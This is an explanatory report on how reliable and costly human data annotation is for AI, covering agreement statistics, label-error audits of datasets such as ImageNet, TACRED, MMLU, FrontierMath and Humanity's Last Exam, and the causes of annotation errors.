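# The reliability and cost of human annotation for AI data, compared with labelling by language models

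## How data are labelled and how reliability is measured

Data annotation means attaching a label, answer, rating or correction to a piece of data, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, a yes or no on whether a comment is abusive, or a solution to a physics problem. The label itself is also called an annotation. In training, AI developers adjust a model until its outputs resemble the annotations. In testing, they count how many of the model's outputs match the annotations. The annotation treated as correct for an item is called its gold label. Gold labels can be wrong, and a model that answers such an item correctly in a test is marked wrong.

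People have traditionally labelled data for AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work, so the case for replacing people depends partly on how good human labels are. Measuring this takes care because the gold labels, the ones treated as correct, are often the best available record of the truth.

### From instructions to gold label

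*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) describes the labelling of German restaurant reviews, which followed the usual stages. For a sentence such as "The waiter was friendly", the annotator follows written guidelines to pick a category (food, service, ambience, price or general), say whether the opinion is positive, negative, neutral or conflicting, and mark the words that name the thing judged. Two people with experience of the task label the sentence independently. They may both choose "service" and "positive" but mark different words.

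After each batch of about 185 sentences, the team measured how often the two annotators agreed, discussed the disagreements, and revised the guidelines where the same disagreement recurred, such as over how to treat job titles. In a second pass, one annotator changed 48 of the 924 sentences, adjusting only the boundaries of the marked words, and the other checked the changes. The team used the resulting labels as the gold labels.

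Adjudication is the step that turns several labels into one. Here the annotators did this by discussion. Other teams let a more skilled third person decide, or keep the label most annotators chose. Dataset papers often don't make clear which method was used. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They found no clear account of adjudication in 46% of the cases where it applied.

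Annotators range from crowd workers to subject experts. Crowd workers take short paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. University researchers also recruit students, sometimes for course credit. Data companies have their own staff or contractors, whom Klie and colleagues place between crowd workers and experts because they are practised at annotation but do not necessarily know the subject. Expert annotators, such as mathematicians or software engineers, have training in the subject. In the papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed, crowd workers and experts did most of the annotating, and experts more often did the checking. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation mentioned training the annotators, though even an expert can be new to a particular set of guidelines.

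### The jobs people do, and where models can take over

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling, evaluation and production. Labelling includes classifying, where the annotator picks from a fixed list, and marking spans, where the annotator also decides which words or which part of an image the label applies to. Annotators have far more room to differ when marking spans. Donhauser and colleagues measured agreement with F1, a score that runs from 0 to 100 in their tables and rises with the share of annotations two people have in common. Their two experts scored 87 when only the category and opinion had to match, and 72 when the marked words also had to match. Crowd workers scored 79 and 32.

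In production tasks, the annotator writes something new, such as a question with its answer. Two good writers will rarely produce the same question, so agreement between them is a poor measure of reliability. Dataset makers instead check the work indirectly. For example, a second person might read the question and choose among candidate answers, and if that choice differs from the writer's answer, the item goes back for review. In evaluation tasks, the annotator judges something that already exists, increasingly the output of an AI model. A judgement about which of two model answers is better is called a preference label.

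A language model can replace or supplement people in any of these jobs, and the synthetic alternatives to human annotation come in three kinds:

- **Models that label.** Researchers put the guidelines and an item into a prompt and record the model's reply as the label. A model used this way is an LLM annotator.
- **Models that write examples.** The model produces the questions, answers or texts themselves. Such material is synthetic data, a term that also covers labels produced by a model and not by a person.
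- **Models that assist people.** In LLM-assisted annotation a person sees, checks or takes direction from a model's output while labelling.

None of these removes the need for trusted labels to check against. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to set aside a gold-labelled subset, keep it out of the prompts, and measure the model against it. One method they list for making that subset is to have a different, strong model draft the labels and a person verify them, so the gold labels can also include model output. They also warn that even a carefully made subset may contain errors. Some tasks need a human annotator however good a model's labels are. Harvey and colleagues point out that a model's rating is the wrong kind of data if the purpose was to find out what people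 prefer.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same label. A team can compute agreement from the annotations alone, which partly explains why it is the more common statistic. Among the papers with human annotation that Klie and colleagues examined, 52% reported some measure of agreement and 18% reported an estimated error rate.

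The plain percentage of matching labels flatters annotators when one label is much commoner than the rest, because two people who mostly give the common label will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for two annotators who label the same items, subtracts that luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and pₑ is the share to expect if each annotator kept to their own overall mix of labels but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose that two annotators, A and B, read 100 comments and mark each as abusive or acceptable:

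| | B: abusive | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abusive** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: acceptable** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They match on 90 comments, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance they would both say "abusive" 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the time and both say "acceptable" 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each annotator had instead called half the comments abusive and they had still matched on 90, pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

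Kappa can also be well below raw agreement in real data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two annotators judged whether 240 model-written accounts of bushfires overstated someone's legal status. They agreed on 90.8% of the accounts, but kappa was 0.558, which implies a chance agreement of about 79%. On a rarer fault, they disagreed about one of the 240 accounts, and kappa was only 0.798.

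Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of annotators, even when some of them skipped items. On ordered or numerical scales, it can also count a small difference between labels as less disagreement than a large one.

Under Krippendorff's rule, labels with an alpha of 0.8 or more are reliable, values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. Klie and colleagues call such cut-offs arbitrary, and they found that most alphas in published dataset papers are below 0.667. A low alpha does not necessarily mean that the annotators were careless. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 papers and interviewed ten researchers, distinguish between annotators who ignore the instructions, instructions that don't settle the case, and data that lack the information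 needed to decide. Some labels also depend on the annotator's own values. When several answers are defensible, the disagreement is human label variation, not error.

High agreement does not show that labels are accurate, because annotators can make the same mistake. Suppose a sentence in a restaurant review praises the food, complains about the service and mentions nothing else, and the guidelines say to leave unmentioned categories blank. Two annotators wrongly believe that every category needs a label, so each writes "positive" for food, "negative" for service, and "neutral" for ambience, price and general. They agree on all five labels, but the three "neutral" labels are wrong because those categories should be blank.

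Two of the students in Donhauser and colleagues' study misread the guidelines in this way. The error was visible in the agreement scores, which fell to about 51 and 52 in two of the five student batches but were above 81 in the others. The spread of the scores suggests that each of the two worked alongside students who had understood the task. If everyone in a batch had misread the guidelines in the same way, the score would have looked excellent.

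A team can also raise agreement in ways that make its labels a less accurate measure of what it set out to study. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues that her team, which was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, switched from single sentences to whole exchanges because agreement would improve. The team then counted a remark once even when the court had heard it three times.

Agreement calls for even more caution when the annotator is an LLM. In Donhauser and colleagues' study, five runs of one model had an agreement score of 97 on the category task, compared with 63 for the students. Yet three of the four systems that the team trained or prompted with these labels did slightly worse with the model's labels than with the students'. Running one model five times is closer to asking one person the same question five times than to asking five people. High agreement between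 runs shows that the model is consistent, but a model that misread the items in the same way each time would score just as high.

### Estimating an error rate when the truth is unknown

An audit is a later review of a dataset that estimates what percentage of its gold labels are wrong. A label error here means a gold label that careful, informed reviewers would reject for the item under the task's own instructions. Reviewers can often reject a label without knowing the right one. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree labelled as a strawberry, where the label is plainly wrong whatever the tree's species. The meaning of an audit's error rate depends on which items the reviewers looked at.

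If experts re-label a random sample of items and judge them correctly, the share of labels they reject is an unbiased estimate of the whole dataset's error rate. The estimate can still be imprecise if the sample is small. Half of the audited samples in Klie and colleagues' survey had 200 items or fewer, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. If the true error rate is 5%, estimating it to within about two percentage points takes about 456 items, and Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500.

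Auditors can also sample each part of a dataset separately and weight the results. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) applied this method to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers dozens of school and university subjects. Reviewers found faults in 57% of the virology questions they sampled, but the weighted estimate for the whole exam was 6.49%.

Checking a large dataset by hand is expensive, so *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a program to choose which items people would check. A model first predicts how probable each label is for each item. The program uses these predictions to estimate how often each class has been mistaken for each other class, which gives an expected number of errors. It then flags that many items, starting with those where the predicted probability of another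 label most exceeds that of the given label. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged item, and the given label counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported it.

For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set. This is a lower bound on the error rate, since nobody had checked the other 44,560 images. When experts later checked a sample from both groups, they found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged. Because most of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true rate was closer to 20% than 6%.

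The estimate depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the errors in the unflagged group, the image showed both the labelled object and another one, so the label was incomplete but not false. Excluding these images from both groups lowers the estimate to roughly 9%.

Auditors often start with the questions that AI models get "wrong", since a faulty gold label is one possible explanation for the failure. The label error rate among these questions can be many times the rate for the whole dataset. Checking only these questions also misses every item where the models reproduced the annotators' mistake.

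TACRED is a set of about 106,000 sentences in which crowd workers labelled how two people, organisations or places are related. Its labels have been checked in all of these ways except with the flagging program. Its makers checked 300 random sentences and found 6.7% wrong. Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, ran 49 models and had trained linguists review the sentences that at least half of the models failed. In the test portion, the linguists changed 49.9% of those labels, against 8.9% in a comparison group that most models had got right. The 49.9% amounts to 960 sentences, or 6.2% of the test portion. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, then had crowd workers re-label the entire dataset under an improved procedure and reported that 23.9% of the original labels were wrong.

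Sample size cannot fully explain the difference, which Klie and colleagues present as a warning about small samples. Finding 20 errors in 300 sentences is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 10%, well below 23.9%, so the standard of judgement must have changed as well. Stoica and colleagues redefined several relations that had confused annotators, including one that affects nearly a tenth of the sentences, so part of their figure may reflect the new instructions rather than mistakes under the old ones.

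The same care applies to newer tests. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software and automatic tests check the repairs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had flawed tests, which is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were invalid, and noted that its estimate depended on how strict the criterion was. The two teams were probably not counting the same faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), errors in the benchmarks explained 63% of the failures that experts audited. That figure doesn't show what share of all the questions are faulty.

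All of these designs rely on reviewers, who also make mistakes. For *M4FC* (2025), a fact-checking dataset, pairs of crowd workers checked labels that a language model had produced. A later manual check of the entire test set found only 0.7% of the labels wrong. The workers had often objected to correct labels, so counting every objection as an error would have substantially overstated the error rate. Northcutt and colleagues' crowd workers did better. On the same flagged images, they reported errors in 42.2% and experts reported errors in 41.4%. Experts can also disagree with one another. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) examines errors in chatbots' medical answers. The specialists brought in to settle disputed labels agreed so little, after correcting for chance, that the study treats their verdicts as one more view of the data rather than as the truth.

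## Error rates in datasets labelled by crowd workers and students

Most published error rates cover a single dataset. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues applied one procedure to ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Other teams have since re-annotated some of the same data more thoroughly and usually found higher error rates.

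### How a program found suspect labels in ten test sets

Their program for flagging suspect labels uses a method called confident learning. It needs only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities, and it works in five steps:

1. A model estimates how probable each class is for each item. A model that had already seen an item's label would tend to repeat it, so the researchers train on part of the data, predict the rest, and rotate until every item has a prediction. For ImageNet they used an existing model that had learned from separate photographs.
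2. For each class, the program averages the model's probability for that class over all the items that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. The program fills in a grid with a row for each given label and a column for each suspected true class. An item counts towards a column if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the most probable class wins.
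4. The program rescales each row to match the number of items that carry that label. The cells where the given label and the suspected class differ then add up to the estimated number of errors.
5. The program flags that many items. It ranks them by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the likeliest other label, and starts from the lowest.

Suppose the model's average probability for "tiger" is 0.8 on photographs labelled as tigers, and its average for "cheetah" is 0.6 on those labelled as cheetahs. A photograph labelled "tiger" with a probability of 0.65 for cheetah counts as a suspected cheetah. One with 0.5 for cheetah and 0.4 for tiger counts as neither, even though cheetah is more likely. Using these averages as thresholds corrects for models being more confident about some classes than others.

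Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a tiger is more likely to be labelled as a cheetah than as a CD player, but every photograph of a tiger is equally likely to be mislabelled. In practice, some photographs of a class are more likely to be mislabelled than others, and the model also tends to misclassify unusual ones. The program wrongly flagged correct labels on several such photographs, including a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane.

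Crowd workers therefore had to check the flags, five to an item. They saw each item next to typical examples of the given class and of the program's alternative, and could choose the given label, the alternative, both or neither. For the two largest sets, the workers checked a random sample of the flags, and the researchers scaled up the result. On average across the ten sets, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels they saw.

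| Test set | Contents | Flagged labels rejected | Errors in the whole set | Errors with an agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% | 3.18% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 19% | 1.54% | 0.74% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% | 2.86% |
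| QuickDraw | sketches | 75% | 10.12% | 5.67% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% | 0.29% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 55% | 2.90% | 0.69% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 73% | 3.90% | 1.61% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 90% | 1.35% | not reported |

The last column is calculated from the published counts and covers only the items where most of the workers chose the program's alternative label. Some of these labels didn't come from paid annotators. QuickDraw's labels are the words that players had to draw in an online game, and the labels for the film and product reviews come from the reviewers' star ratings.

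Like the ImageNet figure, the other error rates are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged items. But this assumes that the workers were right to reject the labels they rejected. An item could count as an error because no answer won a majority among the five workers, as happened with 552 of the 725 errors in IMDB. Some of those film reviews may have been mixed rather than wrongly labelled.

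The workers spent about 5 seconds on each ImageNet photograph, and the experts who later checked a sample spent 67 seconds. The two groups rejected similar shares of the flagged labels but disagreed about what should replace them. The workers chose the program's alternative for 24.7% of the photographs and the experts for 17.7%. The experts more often decided that neither label fitted, perhaps because they knew a better one that wasn't offered. Even corrections that all five workers agreed on were occasionally wrong.

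Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it largely reversed their order on the 1,428 photographs with an agreed replacement label. On these photographs, Northcutt and colleagues found that NASNet, a large model, ranked first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation the researchers offer is that larger models are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes. They then removed correctly labelled photographs from the test set to see how many errors it would take to change the overall ranking. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of originally mislabelled photographs rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

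Part of that reversal may come from how the program chose the photographs. It used predictions from a ResNet-50 model, and the agreed replacement was always that model's highest-ranked label other than the given one. Similar models, such as ResNet-18, therefore had an advantage on these photographs.

### What later re-annotations found

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the original labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, were wrong. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 photographs, marking every object that stood out on first viewing and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. The wrong labels include those of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any class. A third of the photographs show objects from several classes, and for these the team accepted the original label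 if it matched any of the objects.

These new labels aren't definitive either. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and they saw suggestions from models, which may have influenced them. In an earlier re-annotation of the same photographs, called ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two re-annotations and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to the newer one and 15.7% according to ReaL, leaving out a few undecided cases. The two agreed about whether the original label was right for 86% of the photographs. Most labels are right under both, so much of this agreement would be expected by chance, and the figures imply a kappa of only about 0.4. The original label is wrong under both for only about 6% of the photographs.

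Neither has replaced the original. According to Volkov and colleagues, most researchers still use the labels from 2012.

Re-annotation has changed TACRED, the set of sentences about people and organisations, even more. Stoica and colleagues re-labelled the whole dataset in 2021, accepting only crowd workers who got a perfect score on a test. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.77, up from 0.54 for a sample of the original annotations. The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of the sentences, and three-quarters of the changes replaced "no relation" with a relation.

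Some of these changes follow from the new definitions. A city used to count as an organisation's location only if the organisation had its headquarters there, but now a branch office is enough. Labels giving an organisation's location became 67.5% more common on average, which Stoica and colleagues attribute mainly to the new definitions and to better handling of entities that had the wrong type. They also dropped nearly 15,000 sentences, mostly because the marked words were too ambiguous. TACRED's licence does not allow them to distribute a corrected copy, so they published a patch that users apply themselves.

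Many of the errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, arose in copying rather than in judgement, because students collected the questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects and traced them to their sources where they could. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and in MMLU the end of the question had become option A and option D had disappeared. Other errors have no obvious origin. For example, one logic question treats a formula as correct and an equivalent one as incorrect.

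The estimate of 6.49% for the whole exam covers all faulty questions, not just those with wrong answers. More than half of the sampled virology questions were faulty. About a third of the sample had the wrong answer marked as correct, and other questions were unclear or had more than one right answer. Agreement between the experts, measured in five subjects with many errors, ranged from a kappa of 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic. Their judgements were published as a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, and did not replace MMLU's answers.

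POPE tests whether models that describe images mention objects that aren't there. It asks questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" about 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection in which annotators had marked 80 kinds of object. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-label the photographs and agree on each answer. They found that 9.3% of POPE's "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of its "no" answers.

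The false "yes" answers mostly involved lookalikes, such as parsley labelled as broccoli, while the false "no" answers came from objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous questions, the top-ranked model fell to tenth out of 17, and the twelfth-ranked model rose to second. Like the experts who checked MMLU, they released their labels as a separate version.

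### Why annotators get labels wrong

Stoica and colleagues saw several crowd workers take care over the entry test and then label sentences at random to save time. To catch them, the researchers made every fifth sentence a control question, whose answer they already knew, and accepted work only from people who got more than 80% of these right. This excluded about 10% of the workers, some of whom may have been honest but misunderstood the task. In the survey of dataset papers by Klie and colleagues, only 9% of those with human annotation mentioned control questions, and 13% said that they had removed annotators for poor work.

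Careful workers also make mistakes when the instructions are unclear. "He is a native of Potomac" fits two of TACRED's relations, city of birth and city of residence, but workers could choose only one. Stoica and colleagues ruled that "native" refers to birth. In their relabelled version, 44.6% of the sentences originally labelled city of residence have a different label. COCO's annotators evidently differed over whether a teddy bear is a bear, since only some teddy bears are labelled as bears.

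Sometimes the correct label isn't among the options workers are given. The workers who first labelled TACRED saw only the relations that suited the types of the two marked entities, and in a sample of 1,000 sentences, about 5% had a wrong type. For example, the Thomas More Law Center was labelled as a person, so workers were offered only relations that apply to people.

Instructions that avoid these problems are hard to write in advance. Volkov and colleagues began with a detailed study of ImageNet's known faults and expected it to be enough. But their annotators kept finding new questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face, and the team had to revise the guidelines repeatedly during the work. A team using a crowdsourcing platform usually has to finalize its instructions before the work begins. A pilot study is the cheapest way to discover such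 questions early, but only 22% of the papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed mentioned one.

Other labels require knowledge that the annotators don't have. One ImageNet photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from it. Volkov and colleagues' annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes from people who can't tell the two snakes apart would not have helped. But tests written by experts, such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, contain errors too.

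Working conditions may also contribute to errors. The advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of the 69% whose employers set an estimated time for each task, more than half said the time was often too short to do the work accurately. One rater who checked YouTube videos said they were paid for five minutes even if the video lasted three hours.

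Only 14% of the workers said that the standards for staying in good standing with their employers were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. One worker on several platforms complained of having work rejected without explanation, which leaves no way to improve. 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that three-quarters of poor work was due to poor instructions, which sometimes went through three or four revisions in quick succession.

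All of this makes errors likely, but the survey did not measure how accurate the labels were. The organisers found respondents through social media and networks of workers, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The respondents worked for contractors and platforms that serve technology companies, and may not have labelled any of the academic datasets described above.

A new dataset can inherit errors from an old one. POPE's answers come from COCO, and nobody looked at the photographs again, so POPE includes COCO's mistakes. ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that an AI model had failed to classify, draws partly on ImageNet. Although 2,280 photographs with debatable labels were removed, Guo found that none of the answers the test accepts was correct for 32% of the photographs from ImageNet.

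Collecting new photographs may not solve the problem if the class definitions and procedures stay the same. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set, follows ImageNet's original method. Volkov and colleagues looked at photographs on which two very different models gave the same answer. On the original ImageNet, that shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time according to the new labels. On ImageNet-V2, it contradicted the gold label 11.2% of the time. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference means that at least 436 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 labels are wrong.

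### Why the rates differ so much

Having more classes gives labellers more chances to confuse them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are closely related sets of tiny photographs, and the 2021 audit found error rates of 0.54% with 10 classes and 5.85% with 100. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since Caltech-256 has more than either and an error rate of 1.54%. Errors also depend on how similar the classes are and how clearly an item belongs to one of them. Almost anyone can read a handwritten digit, but choosing the emotion in a short comment is often a matter of opinion. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30% of the labels are wrong in GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion.

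Different audits of easy data find similar error rates. The 2021 audit's rate for CIFAR-10 is close to the 0.8% that Guo obtained from a separate collection of about 50 human votes per photograph. On harder data, the result depends far more on the reviewers' rules. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers draw a box around every visible object in COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, and at least 11 people then classified each object. The original annotations were missing 16,219 of these boxes, equal to 44.1% of the original number. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was at least 80% certain from the workers' votes, the number missing fell to 2,685, or 7.3%. Many of the other missing objects were small or in groups that the original annotators had not marked individually.

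The type of error counted matters just as much. Penquitt and colleagues found the wrong class on only 0.7% of COCO's boxes, even under their looser rule, while Neuhaus and Hein rejected 9.3% of the "yes" answers that POPE took from COCO. The rates probably differ partly because Penquitt and colleagues counted a class as wrong only if the re-annotated object belonged to another of COCO's 80 classes. Parsley isn't one of them, so parsley labelled as broccoli would not have counted as an error.

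Error rates also rise steeply when a test keeps only the items that models get wrong, because wrong labels cause some of those failures. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Where the re-annotation gave a clear verdict, 61% of these photographs were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

Klie and colleagues' survey found a mean error rate of 8.27% and a median of 6% among the dataset papers that reported one. These are the closest figures to an overall error rate, but they combine tasks of varying difficulty and reviewers of varying strictness. Most of the individual rates also come from the teams that made the datasets. TACRED's makers, for example, reported far fewer errors than later reviewers did.

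## Error rates in test questions written and checked by experts

Some test sets written or checked by experts also had more errors than their makers estimated, as TACRED did. Subject experts wrote the questions in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and experienced programmers vetted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Later audits found faults in 42% of FrontierMath questions, roughly a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam questions and at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

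### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI funded the work. Every problem has a definite answer, such as a very large whole number, and a program checks the model's answer against it. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) puts the chance of guessing correctly at under 1%. However, an error in the problem, the stored answer or the checking program can cause a model to be marked wrong even when its mathematics is correct.

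Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and others reviewed each one for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to the error rate in ImageNet. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. At that time, Epoch AI, which runs the test, knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

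In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. It released a corrected version on 12 June, with the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
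|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share is higher than the one-third flagged in May, so either the later review found more fatal errors or the count includes less serious ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

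Earlier corrections listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* show that small errors can affect scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the checking program for one Tier 4 problem was faulty. Regrading gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Another Tier 4 problem was misstated, and two models solved it after Epoch AI corrected it. Each of the tier's 48 private problems was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the statement of a public problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written rather than the one its author intended.

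The gap between 5% and 42% is unlikely to be due to chance. If the second reviewers had been able to spot faults in 42% of the problems, they would have found about eight faulty problems in a sample of 20. Problems added after 2024 may have been worse, but the early reviewers probably also missed most of the faults.

In October 2025, Epoch AI counted a Tier 1–3 problem as solved if any model had solved it on any run, which gave 57%. It guessed that repeated runs would raise this to at most 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the other 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The 2026 review found errors in 43% of the Tier 1–3 problems, which could account for all of the 30% that Epoch AI had expected to stay unsolved.

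All models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, and their ranking stayed similar. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the same tiers of the corrected version. Fable 5 is a newer model, so the corrections explain only part of the difference.

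### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. The paper of the same name (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes every solution as unambiguous and easy to verify, but the way the organisers collected the questions made this hard to guarantee. Writers had to show that leading AI models got their question wrong. They also explained the answer, but reviewers didn't have to check the full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. A second round selected the best questions, and the organisers asked the public to report errors after the exam's release.

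In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had experts use its tools to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the questions.

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the gold label was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Some of FutureHouse's other objections are weaker. According to the exam, adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could find no good source for this, which makes the label doubtful, but a record may still exist.

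The exam's organisers then ran their own review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert could flag a question. The organisers considered this rule close to the one FutureHouse had used, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many experts had to object. They also argued that such disagreement is normal in expert-level tests, since doctors often disagree about complex health topics. That is a weak defence, because the exam's answers are supposed to be unambiguous, and a model shouldn't lose a mark for giving an answer that some qualified experts support.

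In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the explanation. Several AI models then each attempted the question eight times, which showed where their answers consistently differed from the gold label. A question passed only if the team's own experts found no problem with the question or the answer.

For questions that seemed repairable, two separate groups of experts proposed corrections, and the team's experts chose between them or combined them. They had to keep what the question was meant to test. The results were:

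- **Sound as written:** 668 questions (27%)
- **Repaired:** 1,143 questions (46%)
- **Uncertain:** 689 questions (28%)

The 73% includes questions whose gold labels were correct. Some of the repaired questions had a fault only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and the uncertain ones may have no fault. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought it could settle the answer objectively.

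The models' scores allow a better estimate. The table below gives the percentage of text-only questions that each model answered correctly, before and after the corrections. The "repaired" columns cover only questions that were themselves changed or whose answers were changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Repaired, original | Repaired, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
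| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions but only 10 overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a change to the question or its answer, and some of the uncertain ones may have needed one too.

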